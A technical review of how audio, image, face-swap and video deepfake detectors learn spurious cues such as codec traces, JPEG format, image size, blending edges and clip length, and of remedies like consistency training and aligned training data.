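Abdullah and colleagues conclude that training on resynthesised speech teaches detectors to associate codec traces with fakes. The first row is the best evidence, because the two groups of detectors perform similarly there on uncompressed audio but very differently on compressed audio. On the other benchmarks, the detectors trained without resynthesised speech were already poor on uncompressed audio, so they had less accuracy to lose. AASIST, one of these detectors, improved with compression on Fake-or-Real, from 44.1% to 24.1%.

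But this is not the only difference between the groups. XLS-R-2B and another of the three, MMS-300M, come from *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2025), which trained them on a wide range of datasets. That paper gave codec speech as an example of "speech with artifacts" and warned that it should not count as deepfake speech. The paper aimed to build a general model sensitive to fine differences in sound, so sensitivity to codecs is unsurprising.

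Bitrate may also explain part of the increase in error. On Fake-or-Real, XLS-R-2B's EER was almost unchanged, at 1.06%, with conventional codecs at 96 kbps, but rose to 35.7% at 12 kbps. BigCodec, a neural codec that compresses much further, to around 1 kbps, raised the EER to 59.4%.

These EERs also don't establish that the detectors reject human callers, because they depend only on the order of the scores. A higher EER means that the detectors are worse at ranking compressed human speech against compressed fakes. This could happen because the human recordings score more like fakes, or because the fakes score more like human recordings.

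### Compressing one class at a time

To separate these possibilities, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed only one class at a time in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*. In the opening example of the bank's ten recordings, the uncompressed human ones scored 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, and the uncompressed synthetic ones scored 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. After compression, the human ones might score 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, and the synthetic ones 0.55, 0.62, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.96.

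| Human speech | Synthetic speech | EER | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20% | |
| Compressed | Compressed | 60% | Full EER |
| Compressed | Original | 60% | H1 |
| Original | Compressed | 20% | H2 |

H1 rises when compression makes human speech look synthetic to the detector, and H2 rises when it makes fakes look human. Each has its own best threshold, so the two don't add up to the full EER. In this example, the codec raised the scores of the human recordings and hardly changed those of the fakes.

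The full EER of 60% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the compressed human recordings now tend to score higher than the compressed fakes. At a threshold of 0.80, three of the five human recordings are classified as fake and three of the five fakes as human. Reversing every verdict would reduce the error to 40%. A fixed rule can also fail this way on a new collection, as the silence rule from ASVspoof 2019 could on In-the-Wild. When Xiao and colleagues trained LWBN on their own dataset and tested it on ASVspoof 5, its EER was 68.0%.

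Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in real detectors. AASIST had a full EER of 63.5% on ASVspoof 2019 with DAC at 0.5 kbps. H1 was high and H2 was low for both DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates. X-Codec, which also encodes information about the meaning of speech, had the opposite effect and mainly made fakes look more human.

The researchers also examined AASIST's internal representation, a list of 160 numbers for each recording. They drew a line from the average for uncompressed human speech to the average for uncompressed fakes and measured where the compressed recordings fell along it. Compression with DAC moved human speech almost all the way to the fakes but barely moved the fakes towards human speech.

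Kim and colleagues warn that a low H2 does not prove that the evidence of synthesis survived compression. If the detector treats the codec's traces as signs of a fake, a compressed fake will still get a high score even if the codec erased all the evidence of synthesis.

### A learned cue or lost evidence?

Xiao and colleagues provide the clearest case of a learned cue. Before they added resynthesised speech to the training data, X-AASIST's EER was 17.8–31.0% on human speech passed through the three codecs whose synthesisers were represented among the training fakes. It was 10.9% on human speech passed through XCodec2, whose synthesiser was not. Less damage from XCodec2 would not fully explain this gap, because the codecs also had different effects when used for training. Adding human speech passed through EnCodec lowered the error on Mimi by 6.5 points and on DAC by 4.4, while adding human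 speech passed through XCodec2 changed both by less than 1.5 points. If the detector had only needed practice with compressed audio, XCodec2 should have helped too. It apparently didn't because the detector had no association between XCodec2 and fakes to unlearn.

AASIST's failure on DAC needs a different explanation. It was trained on ASVspoof 2019, which is older than DAC, so it can't have learned to treat DAC as a sign of a fake. Presumably DAC's decoder leaves traces similar to those of the vocoders in that dataset. The detector did learn what its developers wanted, because those traces are real generation artifacts when a vocoder produces them, but human speech transmitted with DAC now contains them too.

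Other researchers attribute the errors to lost evidence. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors against 18 kinds of alteration and found neural codecs among the most damaging, even when the speech still sounded good. They infer that compression removes traces that listeners can't hear. This surely happens to some extent. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, compared two simple classifiers under seven phone and internet conditions. The equal error rate varied by 13.1 points across the conditions for a classifier that used 36 acoustic features, but by only 3.4 for one limited to four measures of the vocal tract's lowest resonance, although the second was less accurate on clean speech. Compression seems to spare broad properties like this resonance and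 damage finer ones.

A detector can also fail on compressed speech when it had no chance to learn compression as a cue. *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) presents a detector trained on speech without codec effects. On ASVspoof 2021, the detector's EER was 4.0% without a codec, 26.2% with Opus and 41.9% with GSM, an old mobile phone codec. These figures don't show whether the codecs destroyed the evidence or the detector no longer recognises evidence that is still there.

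At the bitrates used in ASVspoof 5, EnCodec leaves plenty of evidence that detectors can use to identify synthetic speech. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an EER between 2.9% and 3.5% under ten of the eleven codec conditions, including EnCodec, and 4.5% under the other. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), which describes a commercial detector, reports 0.28% with EnCodec and 0.35% with MP3 followed by EnCodec. Opening and closing silences can't explain these results, because the organisers removed them from the evaluation recordings.

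The answer is less clear at 0.5 kbps. On the DAC recordings where AASIST's EER was 63.5%, RawNet2's was 25.7%, so some usable difference between human speech and fakes remained. That difference may not be evidence of synthesis. The recordings come from ASVspoof 2019, and RawNet2 could have relied on a long silence before the first word, which would probably survive compression. Kim and colleagues did not test for this.

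*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) does report which class its models got wrong. They were almost perfect on every attack in ASVspoof 5 and made their mistakes on authentic recordings, which the paper attributes to compression. The paper wrongly says that only the authentic recordings were compressed; Wang and colleagues compressed both classes. If anything, this correction strengthens the case that the models treat compression as a sign of synthesis, because they still caught compressed fakes while flagging compressed human speech.

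### Training detectors to ignore codecs

The simplest remedy is to compress some of the real and synthetic training recordings and keep their labels, so that compression no longer predicts the label. Li and colleagues included Opus and EnCodec in the extra training of their most robust detector, and its largest gains came on compressed speech. However, *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports no improvement on ASVspoof 5 from adding random codecs, and suggests that the training data may already have included some types of codec.

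Abdullah and colleagues went further with a method called PCL-NET. During training, it processes each recording together with a compressed copy and minimises the sum of two penalties:

total loss = classification loss + 0.7 × consistency loss

The classification loss penalises misclassifying either version. The consistency loss is the average distance between the network's internal representations of the original and the copy. To reduce this distance, the network has to represent both versions in nearly the same way, which leaves the classifier less information about the codec. After training, the detector needs only the recording it is classifying.

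With the consistency loss, the network's average EER on neurally compressed speech was 12.77%, compared with 28.67% for the seven existing detectors and about 24.1% for the same network trained only on uncompressed speech. The last figure is the fairer baseline because the network is the same. Nearly all of the improvement over it came from Fake-or-Real, where the EER fell from 41.9% to 9.8%, while on In-the-Wild it barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.4%. Because the baseline wasn't trained on compressed speech, the experiment doesn't measure how much the consistency loss adds to ordinary training on such speech.

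The remedy also made detection worse on some recordings. On uncompressed In-the-Wild recordings, the EER rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. On fakes from the codec-based synthesisers in CodecFake+, it rose from 21.8% to 31.3%, although it fell from 29.4% to 23.1% on those in CodecDeepfakeDetection. XLS-R-2B, which performs very poorly on compressed speech, had EERs below 4% on both sets of fakes. A bank choosing between the two detectors would have to weigh missed fakes against rejected customers, and the right choice depends on how many of its callers use neural codecs.

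Kim and colleagues modified the codec rather than the detector. They added small modules to DAC, increasing its size by 1.75%, and trained them to preserve both the sound and AASIST's ability to classify it correctly. At 0.5 kbps, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. The EER of RawNet2, a detector not used in the training, also fell, from 25.7% to 13.2%. Measured sound quality was about the same as in a version trained for quality alone.

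This approach helps only if the companies that run phone and messaging services adopt the modified codec. It is also unclear what the modules preserve, because the training used the true labels and rewarded any change to the sound that moved AASIST towards the correct classification. The codec may therefore have partly learned to distinguish human speech from fakes itself and to exaggerate the difference. Kim and colleagues trained and tested it on ASVspoof 2019 alone, and such exaggeration might not carry over to synthesisers outside that dataset.

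## What do image and face-swap detectors learn from file format, size and blending?

JPEG, the everyday image codec, causes a simpler version of the problem that neural codecs cause for speech. In many image datasets, the photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, while the generated images are lossless files in a few fixed sizes, and detectors of generated images learn both differences. Face-swap detectors, which look for a new face in an otherwise authentic picture, seem to rely heavily on the boundary between the face and its surroundings.

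### The traces of JPEG and resizing

A JPEG encoder divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result. If a pattern has a strength of 37 and its entry is 10, the encoder stores 4 and the decoder restores 40. With the same entry, a strength of 4 rounds to zero and the pattern disappears. Fine patterns usually have larger entries, so fine detail loses the most accuracy. A quality factor of up to 100 scales the whole table, and a lower factor gives larger entries and coarser rounding.

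A decoded JPEG has less fine detail than the original picture and faint steps at the edges of its compression blocks. The strengths of the patterns that make up each block fall on multiples of the entries in the JPEG's quantization table. PNG is lossless, so these traces stay in the pixels when someone saves a JPEG as a PNG.

Many detectors accept only one input size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so their software resizes every image first. It shrinks a 450-pixel-wide photograph by about half, shrinks a 256-pixel generated image only slightly, and enlarges a 128-pixel one. Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, so enlarging an image makes neighbouring pixels unusually similar, while shrinking it packs more detail into each pixel. These traces let the network infer something about the image's original dimensions, which it never receives.

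### JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

GenImage is a benchmark with about 1.3 million photographs and as many generated images. The photographs are JPEGs from ImageNet, most of them saved at quality 96 and many around 450 pixels wide. The generated images come from eight generators and are PNGs that measure 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels square. Researchers usually train a detector on the photographs and one generator's images, then test it on images from the other generators.

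Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, gave the first full demonstration that detectors learn these differences. In all six datasets they checked, including GenImage, the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the generated images were PNGs. The curators of one dataset had saved the photographs as PNGs too, which hides the difference in format but leaves the compression traces. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace the underlying mistake to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the doctored and untouched photographs in a forgery dataset had different JPEG quality factors.

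Grommelt and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on each part of GenImage and then compressed the test images. At quality 95, a level of compression few viewers would notice, average accuracy was only 53.91%. Nearly all the errors were generated images classified as photographs. The detectors seem to have learned to use compression as a sign that an image is a photograph, but compression might also have destroyed the generators' traces. The same ambiguity arises with neural codecs.

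Grommelt and colleagues tested the detector trained on Midjourney's images on real photographs, which have no generator traces for compression to remove. They took lossless photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection and compressed them by increasing amounts.

| File | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs classified as real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

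The detector labelled almost one in five of the lossless photographs as AI-generated, and light compression corrected most of those errors. The detector must have treated JPEG compression, or something that JPEG does to a picture, as a sign of authenticity, because real photographs have no generation artifacts for compression to remove. The photographs were 1,024 pixels square, the same as Midjourney's output, which may help explain some of the errors on the PNGs. But compression didn't change their dimensions, so dimensions can't explain the improvement.

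### Size as a second cue

To study size separately, Grommelt and colleagues first removed the difference in compression. They trained new detectors only on photographs saved at quality 96 and generated images they had compressed to the same quality. Then they measured how often each detector recognised photographs of different sizes.

The detectors made most of their mistakes on photographs about as large as the fakes they were trained on. The BigGAN detector, trained on 128-pixel fakes, correctly classified most photographs but did worse on very small ones. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because its 512-pixel fakes were close in size to most of the photographs, so size did little to distinguish real from fake in training. Some sizes had very few photographs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the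 figure for any single size.

A training step meant to make a detector robust can also create a size cue. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a well-known detector trained on 256-pixel generated images and a mixture of 256-pixel and larger photographs. During training, the developers' software cropped a random 8% to 100% of each image and resized the crop to 256 × 256 pixels. This could only enlarge crops of generated images, but it shrank any crop that covered more than about a fifth of a 640 × 480 photograph. Traces of shrinking therefore indicated a real photograph. The finished detector could classify the same image differently when Rajan and colleagues resized it.

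### What happened after the differences were removed

Matching the compression made the GenImage detectors more robust. Their average accuracy rose from 53.91% to 67.17% at quality 95, but only from 50.58% to 55.07% at quality 60, so heavy compression probably destroys much of the evidence.

Grommelt and colleagues then matched image sizes as well as compression, using photographs 450 to 550 pixels on each side and three generators with 512-pixel output. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Even so, average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a more recent type of network. Matching compression alone had raised accuracy only slightly, so most of the gain came when sizes were matched too.

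Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points of accuracy on Wukong, another 512-pixel generator, which suggests that the shared image size had inflated the earlier score. The gains of 11 and 12 points don't measure only the effect of removing bias, because the researchers also changed how they cropped the images and compressed the lossless test files.

Removing the JPEG difference helped, which is surprising because every part of GenImage has it, so a detector that relied on it should have transferred well from one generator to another. Grommelt and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Without the easy cue, a detector may learn generator traces that also survive resizing. Or the old detectors may have learned something subtler than whether an image was a JPEG. Diffusion models trained on JPEGs can imitate JPEG traces, so a detector might learn to tell real compression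 from one generator's imitation, and the imitation may vary between generators. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Many developers compress random training images to make their detectors robust. This reduces the difference in compression between photographs and generated images but does not fully remove it, because the photographs then go through JPEG twice and the generated images only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces.

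### The same faults in 2026

Spurious cues were well known by 2026, but Singh, Verma and colleagues still found one in their own test data for *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026). They had combined several public detectors and tested them on 2,000 faces, half FFHQ photographs and half images from StyleGAN, a 2019 face generator. Every file was a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel JPEG, so checking format and size would not have revealed the problem.

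In the first 250 files of each class, examined after a reviewer asked about compression, all the photographs shared one quantisation table and all the generated images shared another. The table entries summed to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated images, so the photographs were much more heavily compressed. Every JPEG stores its table in the file header, so a program could separate these files without reading any pixels.

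The combined detector had an AUC of 0.990 on the faces but only 0.411 on 80 screenshots, too few to distinguish that result from chance. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses real and generated pictures alike, so the detectors may have lost a compression cue. The generated pictures may also have come from generators unfamiliar to the detectors. Re-encoding both classes of faces in the same way and scoring them again would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Singh and colleagues didn't do this.

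The detectors had been trained on other datasets, so the tables could help them only if they already associated heavier compression with real photographs. This is plausible because the best of them had been trained on images from the generator ProGAN, and the standard ProGAN dataset is the one in Grommelt's survey whose photographs were JPEGs saved as PNGs.

Biased test data can give misleading results even for a detector that was never trained on fakes. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited methods that compute a score from an existing network without training a classifier. One method passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and measures how much the picture changes. Generated images are supposed to change less. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, one version of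 this method had an AUC of 0.740. Compressing the pictures to quality 50 raised the AUC to 0.762, so damaging the images appeared to improve detection.

Zhou and Wang attribute this to the difference in format. The photographs had already been through JPEG, so compressing them again changed them less than it changed the PNG fakes. When they re-encoded every picture at quality 95 before the test, the increase shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Most of the remaining increase came from BigGAN's small images. These differences are small for 1,500 pictures, and the re-encoded photographs had still been compressed one more time than the fakes. AUC without further compression changed by at most 0.010, so the format difference affected the apparent robustness of these methods more than their basic accuracy.

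Image size mattered far more. With another version of the method, the AUC for BigGAN was 0.911 when the software resized all images to 512 pixels and 0.528 when it left them at their original size. This resizing enlarges a 128-pixel image fourfold, and the resulting smoothness may have affected the score. Midjourney's images, which this resizing shrinks, were easier to detect at their original size, with an AUC of 0.989, compared with 0.834 after resizing.

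### Making every fake from a photograph

A more thorough remedy is to make the fakes differ as little as possible from the photographs. Researchers call this aligned training data. The simplest method relies on how latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, produce images. The model starts with a small grid of random noise, called a latent, and gradually turns it into a description of a picture. The decoder half of its autoencoder then converts the latent into pixels. Every image from such a model passes through the decoder, which leaves traces whatever the picture shows.

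Rajan and colleagues therefore skipped the diffusion process, passing 179,257 photographs through only the encoder and decoder and labelling the results fake. Each copy had the same content, size and proportions as its original, and making it took about a tenth as much computation as full generation. A detector trained this way matched and often outperformed the best existing ones on latent diffusion images. Another detector, trained on abstract pictures drawn by simple computer programs, also worked on natural-looking images, so how closely the real and fake training images match may matter more than what they show.

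The method resembles how developers train detectors of codec-based fakes on resynthesised speech, and it has the same drawback, since a detector may learn to flag authentic photographs that someone has put through such a decoder.

Guillaro and colleagues argue for going further. For their detector, B-Free, they had Stable Diffusion redraw each of 51,517 photographs through its diffusion steps, with the photograph itself as a guide. They also used inpainting, in which the model redraws part of a picture, to make versions with a new object on the original background. Their comparison of training sets covers images from seven generators and three social networks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real and on fake images at a fixed threshold.

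| Fakes used for training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Copied through the autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Copied, with inpainted versions | 95.5% | 83.9% |
| Redrawn by the diffusion model | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Redrawn, with inpainted versions | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Redrawn, with the most varied inpainting | 99.3% | 96.4% |

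The detector in the first row ranked the images well but often misclassified them, because many scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold, as the bank's scores did after the phone network halved them. Alignment corrected much of this. Redrawing alone was hardly better than copying. Combining redrawing with inpainting gave the largest improvement, so B-Free's success depends on the variety of its fakes as well as their likeness to the photographs.

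### Differences that alignment leaves

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a photograph can look identical to the original and still contain more fine detail, because JPEG compression has removed some of the photograph's finest patterns and the decoder adds detail back. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE, a detector that concentrates on fine detail, flagged 93% of autoencoder reconstructions. The rate dropped sharply when they blanked out a small share of the finest patterns.

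Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), copies the finest patterns from the photograph into its reconstruction. It then mixes the two pictures, pixel by pixel:

training fake = r × photograph + (1 − r) × reconstruction

The value of r varies at random between zero and a fixed maximum. A higher value makes the fake closer to the photograph and harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues compressed the fakes in GenImage to JPEG quality 96, then tested detectors on this version of the dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of GenImage's generators and the average for all eight.

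| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Midjourney | ADM | BigGAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 49.7% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| Rajan and colleagues | 99.7% | 97.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 79.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, plain reconstructions | 91.0% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 86.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, DDA | 97.3% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 95.5% |

The last two rows use the same network and training settings, so DDA itself accounts for the improvement from 86.2% to 95.5%. SAFE detected fewer than 1% of the fakes when their finest patterns were replaced with those from the photographs. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors exploit the amount of fine detail, which depends on a photograph's compression history. But the replaced patterns could also have contained real traces of the decoder, so it's hard to tell which SAFE relied on. Testing it on lossless photographs,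 as Grommelt and colleagues did with their detectors, would help distinguish the two explanations. If SAFE flagged many of these photographs as fake, it would be treating ordinary fine detail as a sign of AI.

Researchers also disagree about file format. Guillaro and colleagues say that their method, B-Free, avoids biases in content and coding by building each fake from a real photograph. Chen and colleagues reply that neither B-Free nor the method of Rajan and colleagues aligns the file formats of real and fake images, so a detector could still use JPEG traces as a shortcut. A photograph taken straight from a JPEG file carries traces of its quantisation table, and nothing requires the decoder that generates the fake to reproduce them exactly.

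Even without spurious cues, a detector whose training fakes all come from one autoencoder may learn only that autoencoder's genuine traces. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the method of Rajan and colleagues and found that the detectors worked on generators with the same autoencoder but did poorly on others. The table shows the same pattern, with Rajan and colleagues' detector excellent on Stable Diffusion but close to guessing on ADM and BigGAN, which don't generate images through a latent diffusion decoder. Yet Chen and colleagues also trained on a single autoencoder and did much better on both, perhaps because they started from a stronger pretrained network.

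Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this narrowness "artifact bias" in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. They made a second set of aligned fakes by degrading photographs and restoring them with SRGAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures. A detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on images from diffusion models, and one trained on SRGAN copies did better on images from GANs, an older family of generators that includes BigGAN and StyleGAN. Training one detector on both sets produced a disappointing compromise, so they trained two and combined them. They attribute the compromise to conflict between the two kinds of training example, but their measurements support this only weakly, because the adjustments computed from the two kinds were on average almost unrelated (a similarity of 0.015, where −1 would mean directly opposed).

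Alignment can also remove only the differences its designers know about. In *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors still learn unknown shortcuts, citing as evidence a steep fall in training error within about 100 steps. Such a fall shows that the network learned an easy cue, but that cue may not be spurious, since one generator's real traces can be easy to learn too.

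### Pasted faces

Most face-swap programs don't generate a whole picture. They generate a face and paste it into an authentic frame by alpha blending, which computes each pixel as a weighted average:

new pixel = m × face pixel + (1 − m) × background pixel

The mask value m is 1 inside the face and 0 outside it, and may fall gradually at the edge. Where m is 0.5, a face pixel with a brightness of 200 and a background pixel with a brightness of 100 blend to 150. Even a smooth edge can leave a mismatch, because the face and the background may differ in colour, sharpness or noise.

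In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) propose that leading face-swap detectors mainly detect these mismatches. They studied single-frame detectors trained on FaceForensics++, the most common training set for this task, whose fakes contain pasted faces.

Their first test used self-blended images, which contain no AI-generated pixels. A program takes a real picture, slightly distorts a copy of it, and blends the face from the copy back onto the original. The researchers replaced the fakes in nine test sets with these images. Two detectors, GenD and ForAda, had average AUCs of 97.6% and 97.4%, although neither was trained on self-blended images. A third, FS-VFM, had 90.6%, which is still high for pictures with no generated content, although Yermakov and colleagues treat it as an exception. Distorting the copy also leaves resizing traces inside the face, so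 this test doesn't isolate the effect of the blended edge.

In a second test, the researchers brightened the faces in 178 real videos and pasted them back with either a sharp or a blurred edge. They also adjusted the brightness of the unpasted videos so that brightness alone wouldn't separate the groups. With a sharp edge, brightening the face by 10% gave GenD an AUC above 96%. With a blurred edge, GenD needed about 60% brightening to reach a similar AUC. ForAda and Effort were less sensitive at 10% brightening but reached an AUC of about 98% at 20%, while FS-VFM levelled off near 75%.

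The sharp edge clearly affects most of these detectors. However, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the false positive rate for retouched portraits is still unknown.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the edge?

Yermakov and colleagues also tried to train their detector not to treat blending edges as a reliable sign of a fake. They added 720 self-blended samples, labelled real, to FaceForensics++. The average AUC on 15 test sets fell from 89.3% to 82.8%. When they labelled the same kind of sample fake, it rose to 91.1%.

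This supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis, because the AUC should have fallen much closer to 50% if the detector had learned little besides blending. The detector may have used other evidence, or some blending cues may have survived because self-blended images don't imitate every face-swap program. With Poisson and Laplacian blending, two other ways of merging the face into the picture, the AUC fell only to 88.2% and 87.3%.

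There is stronger evidence that a detector can do about as well as the leading ones on these benchmarks by learning to find blending, whatever those detectors actually use. BlenD was trained on 25,000 varied real images and self-blended versions of real images, with no AI-generated faces. Its average AUC was 91.3%, compared with 90.4% for GenD and 90.0% for FS-VFM, though it probably benefited from having more varied real images than they did. A closer comparison kept the real videos from FaceForensics++ and changed only the fakes. Training on the original fakes gave 88.8%, and training on self-blended ones gave 87.6%.

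Detectors that rely on signs of blending should fail on faces that weren't pasted into an image, and many do. The RedFace benchmark includes both face swaps and entirely synthetic faces. GenD had an AUC of 99.6% on the face swaps but 23.9% on the synthetic faces, which is far below chance and means that it usually gave authentic images higher fake scores than synthetic ones. Effort and ForAda had AUCs of about 30% on the synthetic faces.

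A similar difference appears in DeepSpeak 2.0, a collection of fake talking-head videos. Six detectors had an average AUC of 78–90% on videos from three programs that paste a generated region back into the frame, and 61–70% on videos from three that don't. The programs also differ in other ways, so pasting may not fully explain the difference.

### Is a blending edge a spurious cue?

The PNG format is clearly a spurious cue, since it has no necessary connection with AI. A blending edge, however, is left by the face-swap program itself, so new swaps made the same way will have it too, even outside any dataset. There is little reason to want a detector to ignore it.

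But a blending edge is evidence that someone pasted part of a picture, and people do that without AI. Brightening a face in an ordinary photo editor can leave the same kind of boundary. The rule "an edge means a deepfake" probably works on FaceForensics++ because the authentic videos collected for it happen to contain few such edits. A detector that reports the edge as evidence of AI generation is therefore using a shortcut.

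As with a synthesiser's habitual peak level, how much a detector's reliance on blending edges matters depends on its purpose. An investigator checking whether someone altered the face in a video has good reason to look for such an edge. Identifying fully synthetic people requires a different detector, because their faces were never blended into existing footage.

Adding retouched photographs to the authentic class would weaken the false association. The experiment with self-blended images suggests that this could reduce accuracy on current benchmarks, although those images imitate face swaps closely and ordinary retouching might reduce it less. Yermakov and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of BlenD and FS-VFM, which is less sensitive to edges, raised the average AUC to 94.0%. The combination catches more fakes of different kinds, but an investigator can't tell from the averaged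 score whether the detectors found a pasted region or a generated face. Keeping the two scores separate would preserve at least some of that information.

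## Do video detectors recognise generated clips or the collection a clip came from?

Videos are sequences of images, so video datasets can have the same mismatches in size and compression that mislead image detectors. Their real and generated clips can also differ in length, frame rate and how the file stores each frame. Benchmarks usually take their real clips from one or two collections and their fakes from several generators, so a detector could score well by recognising the collections, without finding any trace of AI generation.

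### How a video file stores frames

Neighbouring frames look alike, so storing each one as a separate picture would waste space. H.264, the codec used for most clips in these benchmarks, has three types of frame. It codes an I-frame on its own, like a still image. It predicts a P-frame from an earlier frame, and a B-frame from frames on both sides of it. For each block of 16 × 16 pixels in a predicted frame, the encoder finds a similar block in another frame and stores the offset between them, called a motion vector. If a ball has moved 12 pixels to the right, the file stores only that offset and any remaining difference between the shifted block and the real one.

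Each frame's header records its type, so a program can count the types without reconstructing any pixels. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for up to 500 clips from each source in four benchmarks. They trained a simple linear classifier on the three counts and always tested it on a generator left out of the training data. Then they tried to remove the differences by re-encoding every clip with the same settings and counting only the frames up to the twelfth P- or B-frame.

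| Benchmark | Typical real clip | Typical generated clip | AUC, original files | AUC, re-encoded and cut to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVidBench | 250 frames at 30 per second | 16 frames at 10 per second | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| AIGVDBench | 158 at 30 | 33 at 24 | 0.997 | 0.633 |
| GenVideo, with added real clips | 89 at 3–30 | 29 at 8 | 0.839 | 0.613 |
| DVF | 484 at 30 | 36 at 8 | 0.893 | 0.625 |

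On GenVidBench, the counts mostly reflect clip length. A typical real clip lasts about eight seconds and a typical fake less than two. The benchmark was meant to be difficult, and *GenVidBench* (2025) describes using different generators for training and testing, and making some fakes from prompts and images based on the real videos. But nearly all its generators produce short clips, so a rule based on length also works on generators not used in training.

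On AIGVDBench, matching only the clips' lengths or only their encoding was not enough. With equal lengths but the original encoding, the AUC was still 0.945, because the first twelve predicted frames of a real clip contained on average 8.7 P-frames and 3.3 B-frames, while generated clips had roughly the reverse. With the same encoding but different lengths, the AUC was 0.929.

Some difference remained after both corrections because the encoder's placement of B-frames, and of new I-frames at changes of shot, depends on the content of each clip. Cakiroglu and colleagues replaced this with a fixed pattern of two B-frames after every I- or P-frame. They also dropped clips shorter than two seconds, because the encoder changes the frame types at the end of a file. On AIGVDBench, this removed a third of the remaining clips, including everything from two generators. All the clips left had identical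 counts, so the AUC was necessarily 0.5.

The frame-type results show how poorly the benchmarks match their real and generated clips, but they don't show that any published detector exploits the mismatch. Most detectors take only decoded frames as input, without the declared frame types. The remaining 0.61–0.63 is also hard to interpret, because the frame types an encoder assigns could partly reflect the generator if motion in generated scenes is easier or harder to predict than in real ones.

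### Comparing real clips with other real clips

Decoded frames also contain information about a clip's origin because they reflect how it was filmed, selected and compressed. Removing all of this information would also remove generation artifacts, so Cakiroglu and colleagues measure it with a real-versus-real baseline. They train the same kind of linear classifier on a detector's features to separate two collections of real clips. Neither collection contains generated video, so an AUC above 0.5 means that the features contain information about where the clips came from.

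GenVidBench allows this test because it has two labelled real collections, Vript and HD-VG-130M. The table compares several sets of features on the original files. CLIP is a general-purpose network that represents what an image looks like. D3 and ReStraV measure how such representations change from frame to frame, while RAFT and FVMD measure movement. WaveRep detects low-level traces in individual frames. The last column gives results after retraining the linear classifier on AIGVDBench.

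| Features | GenVidBench, real vs generated | Vript vs HD-VG-130M | AIGVDBench, real vs generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.722 |
| CLIP | 0.852 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| RAFT | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.648 |
| FVMD | 0.880 | 0.574 | 0.606 |
| ReStraV | 0.931 | 0.586 | 0.673 |
| WaveRep, final scores | 0.996 | 0.534 | 0.981 |
| WaveRep, internal features | 0.999 | 0.777 | 0.999 |

CLIP's features separate real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.852, but they separate the two real collections almost as well, so this score is weak evidence that CLIP detects generation. The two AUCs come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of the score that comes from AI traces. Cakiroglu and colleagues use a gap of 0.15 only as a rough screen. A classifier may also ignore information in its features.

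A more serious limitation of the baseline is that it can't reveal whether a detector depends on frame rate, because both collections it compares consist of YouTube footage at 30 frames per second. ReStraV passed the screen easily, with 0.931 against 0.586, but turned out to depend on frame rate.

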